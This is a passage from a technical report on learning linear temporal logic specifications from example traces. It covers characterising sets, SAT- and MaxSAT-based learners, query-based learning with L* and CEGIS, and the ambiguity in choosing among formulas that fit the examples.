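The ordinals extend the counting numbers 0, 1, 2, … past infinity. The first ordinal after all the finite ones is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and ω + ω is the first ordinal after all of those. A trace of length ω + 1 has a step for each finite number and one more, step ω, after all of them. The truth conditions stay the same. X φ is true at a step if φ is true at the next step, and F φ is true if φ is true at the present step or any later one, even if infinitely many steps lie in between.

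The simplest example is the trace {}, {}, {}, …, {g}, with infinitely many empty steps before the grant. F g ("eventually g") is true of this trace, but g ∨ X g ∨ … ∨ Xⁿ g ("g within n steps") is false for every n, because the grant does not come after any finite number of steps. This one positive trace therefore separates "eventually" from every fixed deadline, which no finite set of finite or ordinary infinite traces can do.

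Some formulas that are equivalent on ordinary traces, such as X F g and F X g, are not equivalent on these traces. If infinitely many steps with only r come before a single grant, X F g is true because the grant comes after the first step, but F X g is false because no step comes directly before the grant.

Nobody can record such a run, though other researchers have used ordinal-indexed traces to model systems that go through several phases or perform infinitely many actions in a finite time. Here they are mainly a device for proofs. They can have finite descriptions, built from single steps by joining descriptions end to end and repeating them forever. Ten Cate and colleagues prove that every formula built with F⁺, ∧, ∨, ⊤ and ⊥ has a finite characterising set of such traces, each with only finitely many infinite stretches. The result also covers F, because F φ is equivalent to φ ∨ F⁺ φ,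 and a mirror-image argument gives the same result with strict "always" in place of F⁺.

### Minimal positive and maximal negative traces

The proof compares traces by whether one embeds in another. A trace u embeds in a trace w if each step of u can be matched with a step of w so that the first steps match, the order stays the same, and everything true at a step of u is also true at the matching step of w. So w is u, possibly with extra steps inserted after the first and more propositions true. If a formula of this fragment is true of u, it is also true of w, because the fragment has no negation and its formulas only require certain things to happen eventually.

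For each formula there is a finite set of short positive traces such that the formula is true of a trace exactly if one of them embeds in it. One can build this set from the parts of the formula:

- For ⊤ it contains only the one-step trace {}, for g only {g}, and for ⊥ nothing.
- For F⁺ φ, put an empty step in front of every trace for φ.
- For φ ∨ ψ, take the traces for φ and those for ψ together.
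- For φ ∧ ψ, combine each trace for φ with each trace for ψ in every possible way, merging the first steps and letting later steps either alternate or coincide.

For F⁺ r ∧ F⁺ g, this gives the traces ⟨{}, {r}, {g}⟩, ⟨{}, {g}, {r}⟩ and ⟨{}, {r, g}⟩. For F(r ∧ g), which is equivalent to (r ∧ g) ∨ F⁺(r ∧ g), it gives ⟨{r, g}⟩ and ⟨{}, {r, g}⟩.

The negative examples must form a finite set of traces such that every other negative trace embeds in at least one of them. For F(r ∧ g), a negative trace can contain only the steps {}, {r} and {g}. If it starts with {} or {r}, it embeds in the endless repetition of {r}, {g}. If it starts with {g}, it embeds in the endless repetition of {g}, {r}.

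These four traces characterise F(r ∧ g) in the whole fragment. Suppose a formula ψ in the fragment fits their labels. If F(r ∧ g) is true of a trace, one of the two positive traces embeds in that trace, so ψ is also true of it. If F(r ∧ g) is false of a finite trace, that trace embeds in one of the two negative traces. If ψ were true of it, ψ would also be true of the negative trace, which contradicts the label. So ψ and F(r ∧ g) agree on all finite traces, which in this fragment makes them equivalent on infinite traces too.

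F(r ∧ g) needs no steps beyond the first infinite stretch, but the formula with two immediate grants and an error does. A trace that makes this second formula false has up to three phases. Errors can occur before the first immediate grant, cannot occur from the first immediate grant to the last, and can occur again after the last. Each phase can have any finite length, so the maximal negative traces contain up to three consecutive infinite stretches. In general, each further level of nesting needs at most one more infinite stretch.

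The theorem doesn't extend much further. Adding negation destroys it, and so does adding X. In a class with F, X, ∧ and ∨, take as rivals to F(r ∧ g) the formulas

F(r ∧ g) ∨ (r ∧ X r ∧ … ∧ Xⁿ r ∧ Xⁿ⁺¹ g)

one for each n. All of them are true whenever F(r ∧ g) is, so only negative traces can exclude them. But no negative trace excludes two. If a trace made the rivals for m and n true, with m < n, it would have a grant at step m + 1, counting from 0, and requests at all steps up to n. Step m + 1 would then have both r and g, and F(r ∧ g) would be true. A finite set of traces therefore leaves infinitely many rivals, however long the traces are. Ten Cate and colleagues leave larger fragments that contain both F and G for future work.

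### How large the sets become

A finite characterising set can be far too large to write down. For a formula with m symbols, the construction gives at most 2^(cm) positive traces, where c is a constant, but the bound on negative traces is doubly exponential in m. Conjunctions multiply the positive traces. Two traces with five steps each after the first combine in 1,683 ways, and two with ten such steps each combine in more than eight million. The algorithm for the negative traces must then block every positive trace, and each step to be blocked can multiply the number of negative traces again.

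Some of this growth is unavoidable. Fortin and colleagues give an example over finite traces with n propositions A₁, …, Aₙ and only the operators F⁺ and ∧. The target is a conjunction of n chains. Each chain leaves out one proposition and goes through the others in order, n times. Each rival formula consists of the target and one more chain, which requires all n propositions to occur in a particular order. There are n! rivals, one for each order, and each positive trace excludes at most one of them. For n = 10, propositions occur 900 times in the target, and a characterising set needs more than 3.6 million positive traces.

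These formulas need large characterising sets because they conjoin several chains, since single chains built with X and F⁺ have characterising sets of polynomial size. The number of propositions isn't the cause, because another target with four propositions and two chains, whose length grows in proportion to n, needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ positive traces. These lower bounds are exponential, so they don't show that doubly exponential size is necessary.

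### Patterns instead of single traces

Ten Cate and colleagues use the same idea to get results for finite traces. In place of a trace that repeats something forever, a designer can give a pattern called a schematic example. It is a sequence of conditions on single steps, in which a starred part may occur any number of times, including none. A starred part can't contain another star, and a pattern can't offer a choice between alternatives, though the condition on a single step may use ∨. A positive label means the formula is true of every trace that fits the pattern, and a negative label means it is false of every such trace.

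One positive and one negative pattern are enough to characterise F(r ∧ g) among all LTL formulas, which no finite set of ordinary traces can do. The positive pattern requires a step with both r and g and allows any steps before and after it. In the negative pattern, no step has both. Every finite trace matches one of the two, so any LTL formula that agrees with the labels has the same truth value as F(r ∧ g) on all finite traces.

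The running formulas about requests and grants have equally short characterising sets:

| Formula | Positive patterns | Negative patterns |
|---|---|---|
| F(r ∧ g) | true∗ · (r ∧ g) · true∗ | (¬r ∨ ¬g)∗ |
| G(r → g) | (¬r ∨ g)∗ | true∗ · (r ∧ ¬g) · true∗ |
| G(r ↔ g) | (r ↔ g)∗ | true∗ · ¬(r ↔ g) · true∗ |
| G(r → F g) | (¬r)∗ and true∗ · g · (¬r)∗ | true∗ · (r ∧ ¬g) · (¬g)∗ |

In the last row, a trace is positive if every request has a grant in the same step or later, and negative otherwise. A trace with no requests is therefore positive.

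Patterns like these are barely examples. A designer who labels (¬r ∨ g)∗ as positive has said that every run with no ungranted request is good, which is half the meaning of G(r → g). The negative pattern supplies the other half, so writing both amounts to restating the requirement in another notation. This can be a useful check on the formula, but it requires the designer to know the general rule, which examples were meant to make unnecessary.

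Ten Cate and colleagues prove that, over finite traces, a finite set of patterns is always enough to identify a formula built with F⁺, ∧, ∨, ⊤ and ⊥. They do this by replacing "forever" in the ordinal-indexed traces with "any number of times". The formula with two immediate grants and an error then needs only one negative pattern, (¬(r ∧ g))∗ · (¬e)∗ · (¬(r ∧ g))∗, which describes the three phases.

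Ten Cate and colleagues believe that patterns can't characterise every LTL formula over finite traces, but they have no proof, and the question remains open. Their patterns can't contain stars inside stars. If they could, they would be able to characterise every such formula, because the finite traces that satisfy an LTL formula form a regular language, and every regular language is a finite union of languages described by patterns without alternatives. A designer could label the patterns for the formula positive and those for its negation negative, and together these would cover every finite trace.

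Finite traces also can't distinguish formulas that differ only on infinite traces. F g means that there is a grant at some point, and F(g ∧ ¬F⁺ g) means that there is a last grant. The two are equivalent over finite traces, because any finite trace with a grant has a last one. If the system grants at every step forever, F g is true but F(g ∧ ¬F⁺ g) is false.

### Why every formula still has a characteristic sample

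No formula of full LTL has a finite characterising set, but every formula has a characteristic sample over finite traces, which is enough for one particular learner to identify the formula. Ten Cate and colleagues prove that these samples exist using identification by enumeration, a technique E. M. Gold introduced in 1967.

The learner has a fixed list of all LTL formulas, for instance from shortest to longest, and always returns the first one consistent with the labelled traces. Let formula k be the first on the list that is equivalent to the target. Each of the k − 1 formulas before it differs from the target on some finite trace. A set containing one such trace for each of them, correctly labelled, rules out all the earlier formulas but not formula k, so the learner returns formula k. Further correctly labelled traces can't make an earlier formula consistent again or rule out formula k.

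The two results are compatible because a characterising set has to exclude every rival formula, of which there are infinitely many, whereas a characteristic sample only has to exclude those the learner ranks above the target. If the learner's list starts with r, ⊤, ⊥ and g, the positive trace {g} excludes r and ⊥, and the negative trace {} excludes ⊤, so the learner returns g. Every g ∨ Xⁿ g with n ≥ 1 is also consistent with these two traces, but comes later on the list. A learner whose list had g ∨ X⁵⁰ g before g would return that formula instead. That learner also has a characteristic sample for g, but the sample must include a trace of at least 51 steps.

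Gold's method can require exponentially many traces, because the number of formulas shorter than the target grows exponentially with the target's length. Ten Cate and colleagues cite a 1972 result by Barzdin and Freivalds that a polynomial number is enough for a suitable learner. Neither result limits the length of the traces.

One way to limit the total length is to translate the formula into a deterministic automaton that reads written descriptions of lassos, and to use a characteristic sample for that automaton. The sample's size is polynomial in the number of states, but that number can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Ten Cate and colleagues give a family of formulas for which no such automaton is smaller. A learner that doesn't use deterministic automata might need a smaller sample, but how much smaller is still unknown.

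## How do learning programs choose among formulas that fit?

Infinitely many formulas of full LTL fit a finite set of labelled traces, but a learning program has to return one of them. In the standard setting, called passive learning, the program receives a sample of positive and negative traces, can't request more, and must return a formula consistent with the sample. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, survey the programs that do this. The programs differ in how they search and how they choose among consistent formulas, and each way of choosing amounts to a guess about what the designer meant.

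### Fitting the sample is easy

A consistent formula always exists, provided no trace has both labels. Any positive trace differs from any negative trace at some step, where some proposition is true in one and false in the other. A formula such as X X g or X X ¬g is therefore true of the positive trace and false of the negative one. For each positive trace, joining such formulas with ∧, one for each negative trace, gives a conjunction that separates it from all the negative traces. Joining these conjunctions with ∨ gives a formula that is true of every positive trace and false of every negative one.

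Suppose the designer has G(r → F g) in mind and supplies four infinite traces. The two good ones repeat {r}, {g} and {r}, {r}, {g}. The two bad ones are {r} forever, and {g} followed by {r} forever. The construction gives

(r ∧ X g) ∨ (r ∧ X X g)

which requires a request at the first step and a grant at the second or third. It ignores all later requests and rejects every run that starts without one. A program can therefore fit the whole sample and still miss the requirement completely.

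### The smallest formula

*Learning Linear Temporal Properties* sets the task of finding a consistent formula of minimal size, where size is the number of distinct subformulas. G(r → F g) has size five, because its subformulas are r, g, F g, r → F g and the whole formula. Half of the twelve entries in Neider and Roy's comparison of learning methods guarantee a smallest formula.

The table shows what this rule does as the designer adds traces one at a time. The operators are ¬, ∧, ∨, →, X, F, G and U.

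| Trace added | Label | A smallest formula that fits so far |
|---|---|---|
| {r}, {g}, repeated | positive | r |
| {r}, repeated | negative | X g, or F g |
| {r}, {r}, {g}, repeated | positive | F g |
| {g}, then {r} repeated | negative | G F g |
| {}, repeated | positive | G F ¬r |
| {r}, then {} repeated | negative | G(r → F g) |

After two traces, X g and F g both fit and have the same size. The third trace separates them because its first grant comes at the third step. After five traces, one of the smallest formulas that fit is G F ¬r, which requires infinitely many steps without a request but puts no condition on grants. The intended formula is among the smallest only after the sixth trace, and the designer had to choose that trace well.

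The search uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of Boolean variables that satisfy a propositional formula. For a given size n, the encoding works as follows:

1. Number the subformulas of the unknown formula from 1 to n, so that each has a higher number than its parts. The whole formula is number n.
2. Introduce variables for the label of each subformula, which is a proposition or an operator, and for the numbers of its parts. Add constraints that give every subformula exactly one label and the right parts.
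3. For every trace in the sample, every subformula i and every step t, introduce a variable that means "subformula i is true at step t of this trace". Tie these variables to the labels through the truth conditions of LTL. If i is X applied to j, for example, i is true at a step exactly if j is true at the next one, and the step after the end of a lasso's loop is the loop's first step.
4. Require subformula n to be true at the first step of every positive trace and false at the first step of every negative one.

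The program tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the solver finds a solution, then reads the formula off the labels. It always stops, because the long formula constructed above is consistent with the traces. For the first two traces in the table, n = 1 fails because r is true of both traces and g is true of neither. With n = 2, the solver can label subformula 1 with g and subformula 2 with either X or F. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* imposes no preference among smallest formulas, so whether the program returns X g ("at the second step") or F g ("eventually") depends on the solver's internal workings. The user can ask for more solutions, but has to know that more may exist.

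### Why prefer short formulas?

People find short formulas easier to read and check. A standard statistical argument from learning theory also favors them. Suppose a class contains M formulas, including the intended one, and the sample consists of N random traces from some source. A formula that misclassifies more than 5% of the traces from that source fits the whole sample with probability at most 0.95ᴺ. The probability that any such formula in the class fits is therefore at most M × 0.95ᴺ.

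*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) works with up to 5.1 million candidate formulas. With that many candidates, 360 random traces bring the probability below 5%. For LTL without U, the number of formulas grows roughly sevenfold with each extra unit of size (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021, *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*). Each extra unit therefore requires about 38 more traces.

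The argument guarantees only that the formula is nearly right on traces from the same source, and G F g can be nearly right without being what the designer meant. Any class of 5.1 million formulas gives the same guarantee, however long the formulas are, as long as someone fixed the class before seeing the traces and it contains the target. So preferring short formulas makes sense only if the designer's requirement is short in the notation that the program uses.

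That depends on choices that have little to do with the system:

- Adding ↔ to the list of operators changes the last row of the table. The formula r ↔ F g has size four and fits all six traces. It says that the first step has a request exactly if there is ever a grant.
- Suppose the traces also record a proposition q that is true whenever no request is waiting. G F q then expresses the designer's requirement with size three instead of five.
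- Programs count size differently. Roy and Huang count a negated proposition as a single symbol, which makes G F ¬r as small as G F g. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, point out that F G p ∨ F G p is smaller than F p ∨ F G p if repeated subformulas count once, and larger if they count every time.

### When the smallest formula is too hard to find

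Corto Mascle, Nathanaël Fijalkow and Guillaume Lagarde proved that deciding whether a consistent formula of a given size exists is NP-complete for many fragments of LTL. Benjamin Bordais, Daniel Neider and Rajarshi Roy (2025) extended the analysis to logics that quantify over possible futures. The problem is hard even for formulas that use only X, ∧ and one proposition. For example, a positive trace might have a grant at each of its n steps, while several negative traces each lack grants at some of these steps. A formula made of g, X and ∧ requires grants at certain steps, and it fits if every negative trace lacks a grant at one of them. If one negative trace lacks only the last grant, every consistent formula must require a grant at the last step, which takes n − 1 uses of X. If size counts every occurrence of a symbol, the smallest consistent formula is then the one that requires grants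 at the fewest steps. Finding the fewest steps such that every negative trace lacks a grant at one of them is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard.

Faster programs therefore do not guarantee minimality, at least for larger formulas. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) presents Bolt, a program that enumerates formulas up to about size eight and then combines them using only ∧ and ∨. In tests on more than 15,000 learning tasks, Bolt was over 100 times faster than earlier programs on more than 70% of the tasks, and its formulas were as small or smaller in 98% of cases.

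When several formulas have the same truth value at every step of every trace in the sample, Bolt keeps only one of them to save memory. It can still fit the sample, but it may discard the intended formula. For example, on the finite traces {r}, {g} and {r}, {r}, the formulas F g, G F g and G(r → F g) are all true at both steps of the first trace and false at both steps of the second. Bolt reaches F g first, so the other two never become candidates.

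### Templates and constraints

A designer who knows something about the form of the requirement can use that knowledge to guide the program's choice. The oldest method is to provide a template such as G(? → F ?), whose gaps the program fills. Zhang and colleagues let the user write constraints on the formula's syntax in first-order logic, along with goals such as using a certain proposition as often as possible. Their program, ATLAS, translates these constraints and goals into a MaxSAT problem, in which the solver must satisfy some constraints and satisfies the others as far as possible.

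Zhang and colleagues' main example is a faulty algorithm for two processes that share a resource. Each process raises a flag, waits until the other's flag is down, enters its critical section (the part of the code that uses the resource), and lowers its flag. Given one good trace, a learner that looks for the smallest formula may return the proposition "process 0 is at its first instruction". More good traces don't help, because every run starts there. Zhang and colleagues then asked for a formula G φ in which φ has no temporal operators and mentions the critical sections as often as possible. ATLAS returned a formula meaning that the two processes are never in their critical sections together.

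The algorithm can also get stuck with both processes waiting. Given a trace of this as a negative example and the template G(? → F ?), a learner may return "whenever process 0 waits, it eventually gets back to its first instruction". This excludes the bad trace, but the natural requirement is that the process eventually enters its critical section. ATLAS found the formula for that requirement after the user added the constraint that the instruction in the second gap must come after the one in the first.

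In both cases, the constraint identifies the requirement at least as much as the traces do. Someone who tells the program to look for a condition on critical sections that must always hold has nearly written down mutual exclusion already. Relying on such knowledge is reasonable, since it is often easier to state than the formula.

### Formulas that a system can realise

For synthesis, the formula also has to be realisable, and a learner that doesn't distinguish inputs from outputs may return one that isn't. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a buffer controller, ATLAS with no constraints returned F x, which is unrealisable because the environment controls the request line x.

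Their own program, GR1Mine, returns only formulas in GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of Rank 1. A GR(1) formula requires the system to keep certain guarantees if the environment keeps certain assumptions. The assumptions and guarantees can each include a condition on the first step, a condition on every pair of consecutive steps, and conditions that must hold infinitely often. Apart from "always" and "infinitely often", the conditions are purely propositional. Synthesis for GR(1) takes time polynomial in the number of states of the game between system and environment, which avoids the doubly exponential time of synthesis for full LTL.

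GR1Mine also tries simple formulas first. It starts with few conditions of one literal each (a proposition or its negation) and adds more until a SAT solver finds a fit. Kouteili and colleagues tested it on 60 GR(1) specifications of hardware and 60 specifications of other forms. For each, they generated 20 positive and 20 negative six-step lassos. With a three-minute limit, GR1Mine found a consistent formula for all 60 GR(1) specifications and 38 of the others. ATLAS without constraints did so for 33 and 18, respectively.

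A benchmark counts as solved if the program returns any formula that separates the 40 traces, so these figures don't measure whether it recovered the original specification. Kouteili and colleagues then checked whether each formula was realisable, and found that all 98 from GR1Mine and 39 of the 51 from ATLAS were. They don't report whether the formulas were equivalent to the originals, or whether controllers built from them would satisfy the originals. Realisability is a sensible filter, but a weak one for choosing among the formulas in this report's running example, because G(r → g), G(r ↔ g) and G(r → F g) are all realisable.

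The restriction to GR(1) can also exclude the intended formula. Compare these two traces:

- {r}, {}, {r}, {}, {g}, then {} forever
- {r}, {}, {g}, {}, {r}, then {} forever

G(r → F g) is true of the first trace and false of the second, but both traces have the same first step, the same pairs of neighbouring steps, and the same step repeated forever. A GR(1) formula can't depend on anything else, so no GR(1) formula over r and g is equivalent to G(r → F g). Adding the proposition q from above would solve this, but then the traces would have to record q.

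### Samples with wrong labels

If some labels may be wrong, a formula that fits all of them can be needlessly complicated, so the usual response is to allow some errors. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) states the problem as finding the smallest formula that misclassifies at most a given share of the traces. Neider and Roy describe a related method by Jean-Raphaël Gaglione and colleagues that uses a MaxSAT solver. The solver must satisfy the rules of syntax but can violate labels, and it violates as few as possible.

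Allowing errors means treating a trace that spoils a simple formula as more likely to be a mistake than an important exception. Suppose the designer gives the first five traces in the table, all correctly labeled, and allows an error rate of 20%, so the program may ignore one trace. The single smallest formula is then ¬g, which forbids a grant at the first step. It misclassifies only the trace that repeats {r} forever, which is the clearest example of what the designer wanted to rule out.

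A real sample would be larger, but the risk remains for rare events. If one trace in a hundred shows a request that never gets a grant, a program with a 1% error allowance can treat that trace as noise. Raha and colleagues compared their program's running time with that of the MaxSAT method on 256 samples, at error allowances of 1%, 5% and 10%. The comparison doesn't show how often the traces that either program ignored were actually noise.

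### Positive traces only

Logs of a working system usually contain no negative traces. The smallest consistent formula is then "true", which holds for every trace. Neider and Roy describe an alternative that Roy and colleagues proposed. The user sets a maximum size, and the program looks for a formula within that limit that fits all the positive traces and is as strict as possible. This means that no other such formula allows only a proper subset of the same traces. The program starts with one formula and looks for a stricter one that still fits. If it finds one, it takes a trace that only the looser formula allows, treats that trace as a negative example, and searches again.

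Choosing the strictest formula assumes that the system would have shown any behaviour the requirement permits. The bound n determines how far the program generalises. With a very large n, the strictest formula describes only the recorded lassos. With n = 1 and the single trace that repeats {r, g}, {}, both r and g fit and neither is stricter, so the rule doesn't choose between them.

Some bound of this kind is unavoidable. Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every language in a class from positive examples alone if the class contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. LTL over finite traces defines such a class, because every finite set of traces has a formula that describes it, and the formula "true" describes the infinite set of all traces.

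To see why, suppose a learner receives positive traces one at a time and returns a formula after each. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right formula whenever the sequence includes every trace the target allows. Suppose the sequence repeats one trace until the learner's formula allows only that trace. This must happen eventually, because the target might allow nothing else. The sequence then adds a second trace and repeats the two until the formula allows exactly those two, and it continues like this through all finite traces. The full sequence contains every finite trace, so the target is "true", but the learner changes its formula infinitely often and never settles.

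With a fixed n there are only finitely many inequivalent formulas, and the strictest-formula rule works in the limit. The examples eventually rule out every formula that forbids a trace the target allows. The remaining formulas allow every trace the target allows, and the target is the strictest of them.

### How often do programs recover the intended formula?

Most evaluations don't answer this question. Bathie and colleagues report Bolt's speed and the size of its formulas. Kouteili and colleagues report GR1Mine's speed, the number of benchmarks it solved and whether its formulas are realisable. Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring whether a program recovers the intended formula. For each of 138 problems, they chose a set of expected formulas in advance and gave each program 180 seconds to find one. They gave ATLAS suitable constraints. Flie, the program from *Learning Linear Temporal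 Properties*, listed consistent formulas until an expected one appeared. LTLSketcher, a template-based program, had one attempt with the closest template it could express.

| Problems | Traces per problem | ATLAS | Flie | LTLSketcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-process algorithm | 12–16 | 30 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Voting machine | 8–19 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Repairing a robot arm's specification | 4–16 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
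| Weakening an invariant | 20–200 | 53 of 78 | 30 of 78 | 11 of 78 |

Without constraints, Flie found an expected formula in 35 of 138 problems (25%), even though it could list alternatives for three minutes. Its first answer was presumably right less often. ATLAS succeeded in 82%, using constraints supplied by researchers who knew which formulas they expected. The researchers acknowledge that they built the problems to show the value of constraints, so the gap may be smaller on other problems.

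Results are better when the traces are random and the target is a simple pattern. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* describes 192 samples of 50 to 5,000 random lassos, labeled by common patterns such as G ¬p. A second version of the program learned formulas from small subsets of each sample and combined them in a decision tree that classified the whole sample. The trees needed an average of 3.05 formulas with subsets of three positive and three negative traces, 1.47 with six of each, and 1.2 with ten of each. A single formula learned from about 20 traces therefore usually fitted hundreds or thousands of others, and the paper mentions that this formula was often the original pattern. The program ran out of time on four samples with subsets of six and on eight with subsets of ten, so those averages may be too low.

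Raha and colleagues report that their program exactly recovered one larger formula, F a₁ ∧ F a₂ ∧ F a₃ ∧ F a₄ ∧ F a₅, from samples of 200 traces. It found the formula in 0.7 seconds on average, then timed out while searching for a smaller one.

A calculation for G(r → F g) suggests why random traces work so well. Suppose completed traces have ten steps, and r and g are each true at any step with probability one half, independently. G(r → F g) is false of a trace exactly if the last non-empty step is {r}, so it is true of about two thirds of the traces. The smaller formula G F g requires a grant at the last step, so it is false of every negative trace and true of three quarters of the positive ones. A learner that prefers small formulas can't return G(r → F g) until its examples include a positive trace without a final grant. The chance that they include none is 24% after five positive traces,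 6% after ten and 0.3% after twenty.

Recorded runs aren't random in this way. If an engineer always stops recording at a grant, every positive trace ends with a grant, and G F g still fits after a million traces.

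## Which questions and counterexamples remove the ambiguity?

A program that can ask the designer questions can test runs that the recordings don't contain. If every recorded run ends at a grant, both G F g and G(r → F g) fit them all, but the program can distinguish the two formulas by asking whether the completed run {r, g}, {} is acceptable. The only request in this run gets a grant at once and the last step is idle, so G(r → F g) is true of the run and G F g is false. The designer's answer therefore rules out one of the two formulas.

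### Two kinds of counterexample

"Counterexample" has two meanings here, and only the second helps with ambiguity. A model checker tests whether a system satisfies a written formula and, if it doesn't, prints a run that violates the formula. A person who knows the intended function can also give a counterexample, a run where the system does something she doesn't want.

Suppose the designer wants the system to copy r to g but has written only G(r → g), and a synthesis tool returns the function that always grants. The model checker reports no violation, because every request gets a grant. The designer sees the problem at the first step without a request, where the system grants but shouldn't.

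Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) is widely used to build programs from the first kind of counterexample. A learner proposes a candidate, a verifier looks for a run that violates the specification, and the learner then proposes a candidate that also handles that run correctly. Suppose the learner chooses among the 16,384 functions for the first three steps, and the specification is G(r → g). The formula fixes seven of the 14 labels, and each counterexample corrects at least one of them, so the loop ends after at most seven counterexamples. It can end at any of the 128 functions that satisfy the formula, depending on the order in which the learner tries them. The verifier can't narrow these down, because none of them violates the formula. The designer's complaint about the first idle step reduces them to 64 by fixing a label that the formula leaves free.

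Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, distinguish subsumption queries from equivalence queries. A subsumption query checks whether the specification allows everything the candidate program does, which suits a partial specification that several programs satisfy. An equivalence query checks whether the candidate is the only correct program. For input-output functions, the two queries have the same answer only if the specification is complete.

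### Angluin's L∗ algorithm

In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, Angluin (1987) showed that a learner can identify any regular language exactly with two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether the learner's hypothesis is correct and, if it isn't, for a string it misclassifies. Her algorithm, L∗, also works for Mealy machines, where a membership query asks for the output after a given input sequence.

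One example is the system mentioned earlier, which grants every request and also grants from the third consecutive idle step onwards. L∗ keeps a table with a row for each input history and a column for each continuation. Each entry is the system's last output when the history is followed by the continuation. Inputs are written as 1 for a request and 0 for none, and outputs as 1 for a grant and 0 for none. L∗ treats histories with identical rows as the same state.

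1. L∗ starts with the empty history and the continuations 0 and 1. The system doesn't grant on 0 and does on 1. The same is true after one idle step and after one request, so all rows agree. The first hypothesis has a single state and copies r to g.
2. L∗ asks an equivalence query. The designer says no and gives the inputs 0, 0, 0, for which she wants the outputs 0, 0, 1.
3. L∗ adds the beginnings of this counterexample as rows. The empty history and the history 0 still have equal rows, but one more idle step takes them to histories with different rows. They can't be the same state, so L∗ adds the continuation 0, 0 as a column to separate them.
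4. The table now has three different rows, so the next hypothesis has three states. The designer accepts it.

| History | then 0 | then 1 | then 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These are the three rows that became states. The full table has nine rows and needs the outputs for 23 input sequences. Nine of those sequences end in a request, so G(r → g) already determines the output, and the designer has to supply the other 14.

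Each counterexample adds at least one state to the next hypothesis, and no hypothesis has more states than the smallest correct machine. If that machine has n states, learning it therefore takes at most n equivalence queries. The number of membership queries is polynomial in n, in the number of input letters and in the length of the longest counterexample. *L∗ Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata* (2016) describes a slightly later variant in which the number of membership queries grows only with the logarithm of that length.

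L∗ needs equivalence queries unless it is given a bound on the number of states. Moore proved that without such a bound, no finite experiment is enough to identify the system.

Formulas over infinite traces cause a different problem. Fisman's *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* explains that learning algorithms of this type typically rely on matching an automaton's states to the continuations allowed after each history. For G F g, which requires grants to keep coming, the same infinite continuations are allowed after every finite history, so all rows would be equal and would give only one state. An automaton with one state visits it forever on every trace, so the states it visits don't show whether grants keep coming.

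### Asking where two candidates disagree

An equivalence query asks the designer to find the mistake herself. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, avoid most such queries when they synthesise loop-free programs from examples. In Jha and Seshia's account, the method works like this:

1. Find a candidate that fits all the examples so far.
2. Search for a second candidate that also fits them, together with an input on which the two give different outputs. This is a distinguishing input.
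3. Ask the oracle for the right output on that input, add the answer to the examples, and start again.
4. When no second candidate exists, ask once whether the remaining one is correct.

A solver can do the second step because it requires no information about what the designer wants. The step is the uniqueness test from earlier in this report, with the answers added to the formula. The person has to judge only one run at a time, and every answer eliminates at least one of the two candidates. The method also suits problems where a full check is too hard for a computer. Jha and Seshia's example is malware deobfuscation, finding a readable program that does the same thing as deliberately unreadable code.

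The last step is still necessary because the intended program may not be among the candidates. If it isn't, the questions can run out while a wrong program remains.

### How many questions does it take?

At horizon three, G(r → g) and the trace with inputs 1, 0, 1 leave 64 functions. Singling one out takes at least six yes-or-no answers, and six are enough because the designer can settle each of the six free labels with one question, such as "should the system grant if the first two steps are idle?"

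If she instead gives the outputs for a whole input sequence, four more traces are enough. The trace for inputs 0, 0, 0 fixes three free labels and leaves eight functions. Then 0, 1, 0 leaves four, 1, 0, 0 leaves two and 1, 1, 0 leaves one. Three traces would be too few, because each of these four sequences ends at a free label that no other three-step trace reaches.

The designer's task soon becomes impractical as the horizon grows. At horizon ten, with only G(r → g) to start from, the designer would have to answer 1,023 yes-or-no questions or give the outputs for 512 input sequences.

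A bound on memory helps much more. Of the functions that a two-state machine can compute, 13 fit both the formula and the trace. If the designer says that three idle steps in a row should get no grants, copying is the only function left. If she says that only the third idle step should get a grant, none of the 13 remains, which at least shows that two states are too few.

The teaching dimension of a class is the smallest number of examples with which a helpful teacher can identify any member. For the 64 functions and three-step traces, it is four. Jha and Seshia prove that, for a finite class, the teaching dimension is a lower bound on the number of counterexamples CEGIS needs to be sure of finishing. The teaching dimension can be far larger than the base-2 logarithm of the class's size. With the combination locks described earlier, for example, an answer that shows one code to be harmless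 leaves every code that wasn't in the trace still possible.

Jha and Seshia found that, for infinite classes of programs, giving a learner the smallest counterexamples instead of arbitrary ones does not change which classes it can eventually learn. If each counterexample must be smaller than some positive example the learner has already seen, a learner with unlimited memory can learn only some of those classes. With limited memory, the same restriction makes some additional classes learnable and others unlearnable. These results do not cover how quickly a learner succeeds.

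### When the oracle is a person

Equivalence queries are easy to pose to a computer that has a reference program. To answer one, a person has to read the proposed formula or machine, compare it with what she wants in every situation, and construct a run that shows any mistake. Roy and Huang leave equivalence queries out of their learner because they don't expect non-experts to be able to judge whether a formula exactly captures their intent.

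One replacement is random testing, which Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) compares with equivalence queries. Ghosh and Neider (2020), in *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, use it to find an LTL formula that describes which sequences a neural network accepts. When their program proposes its i-th formula, it compares the formula with the network on

(i ln 2 − ln δ) / ε

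random sequences, rounded up. If they disagree on one, that sequence is the counterexample. A formula that is wrong on at least a share ε of sequences passes round i with probability at most δ/2ⁱ, and these probabilities add up to at most δ over all rounds.

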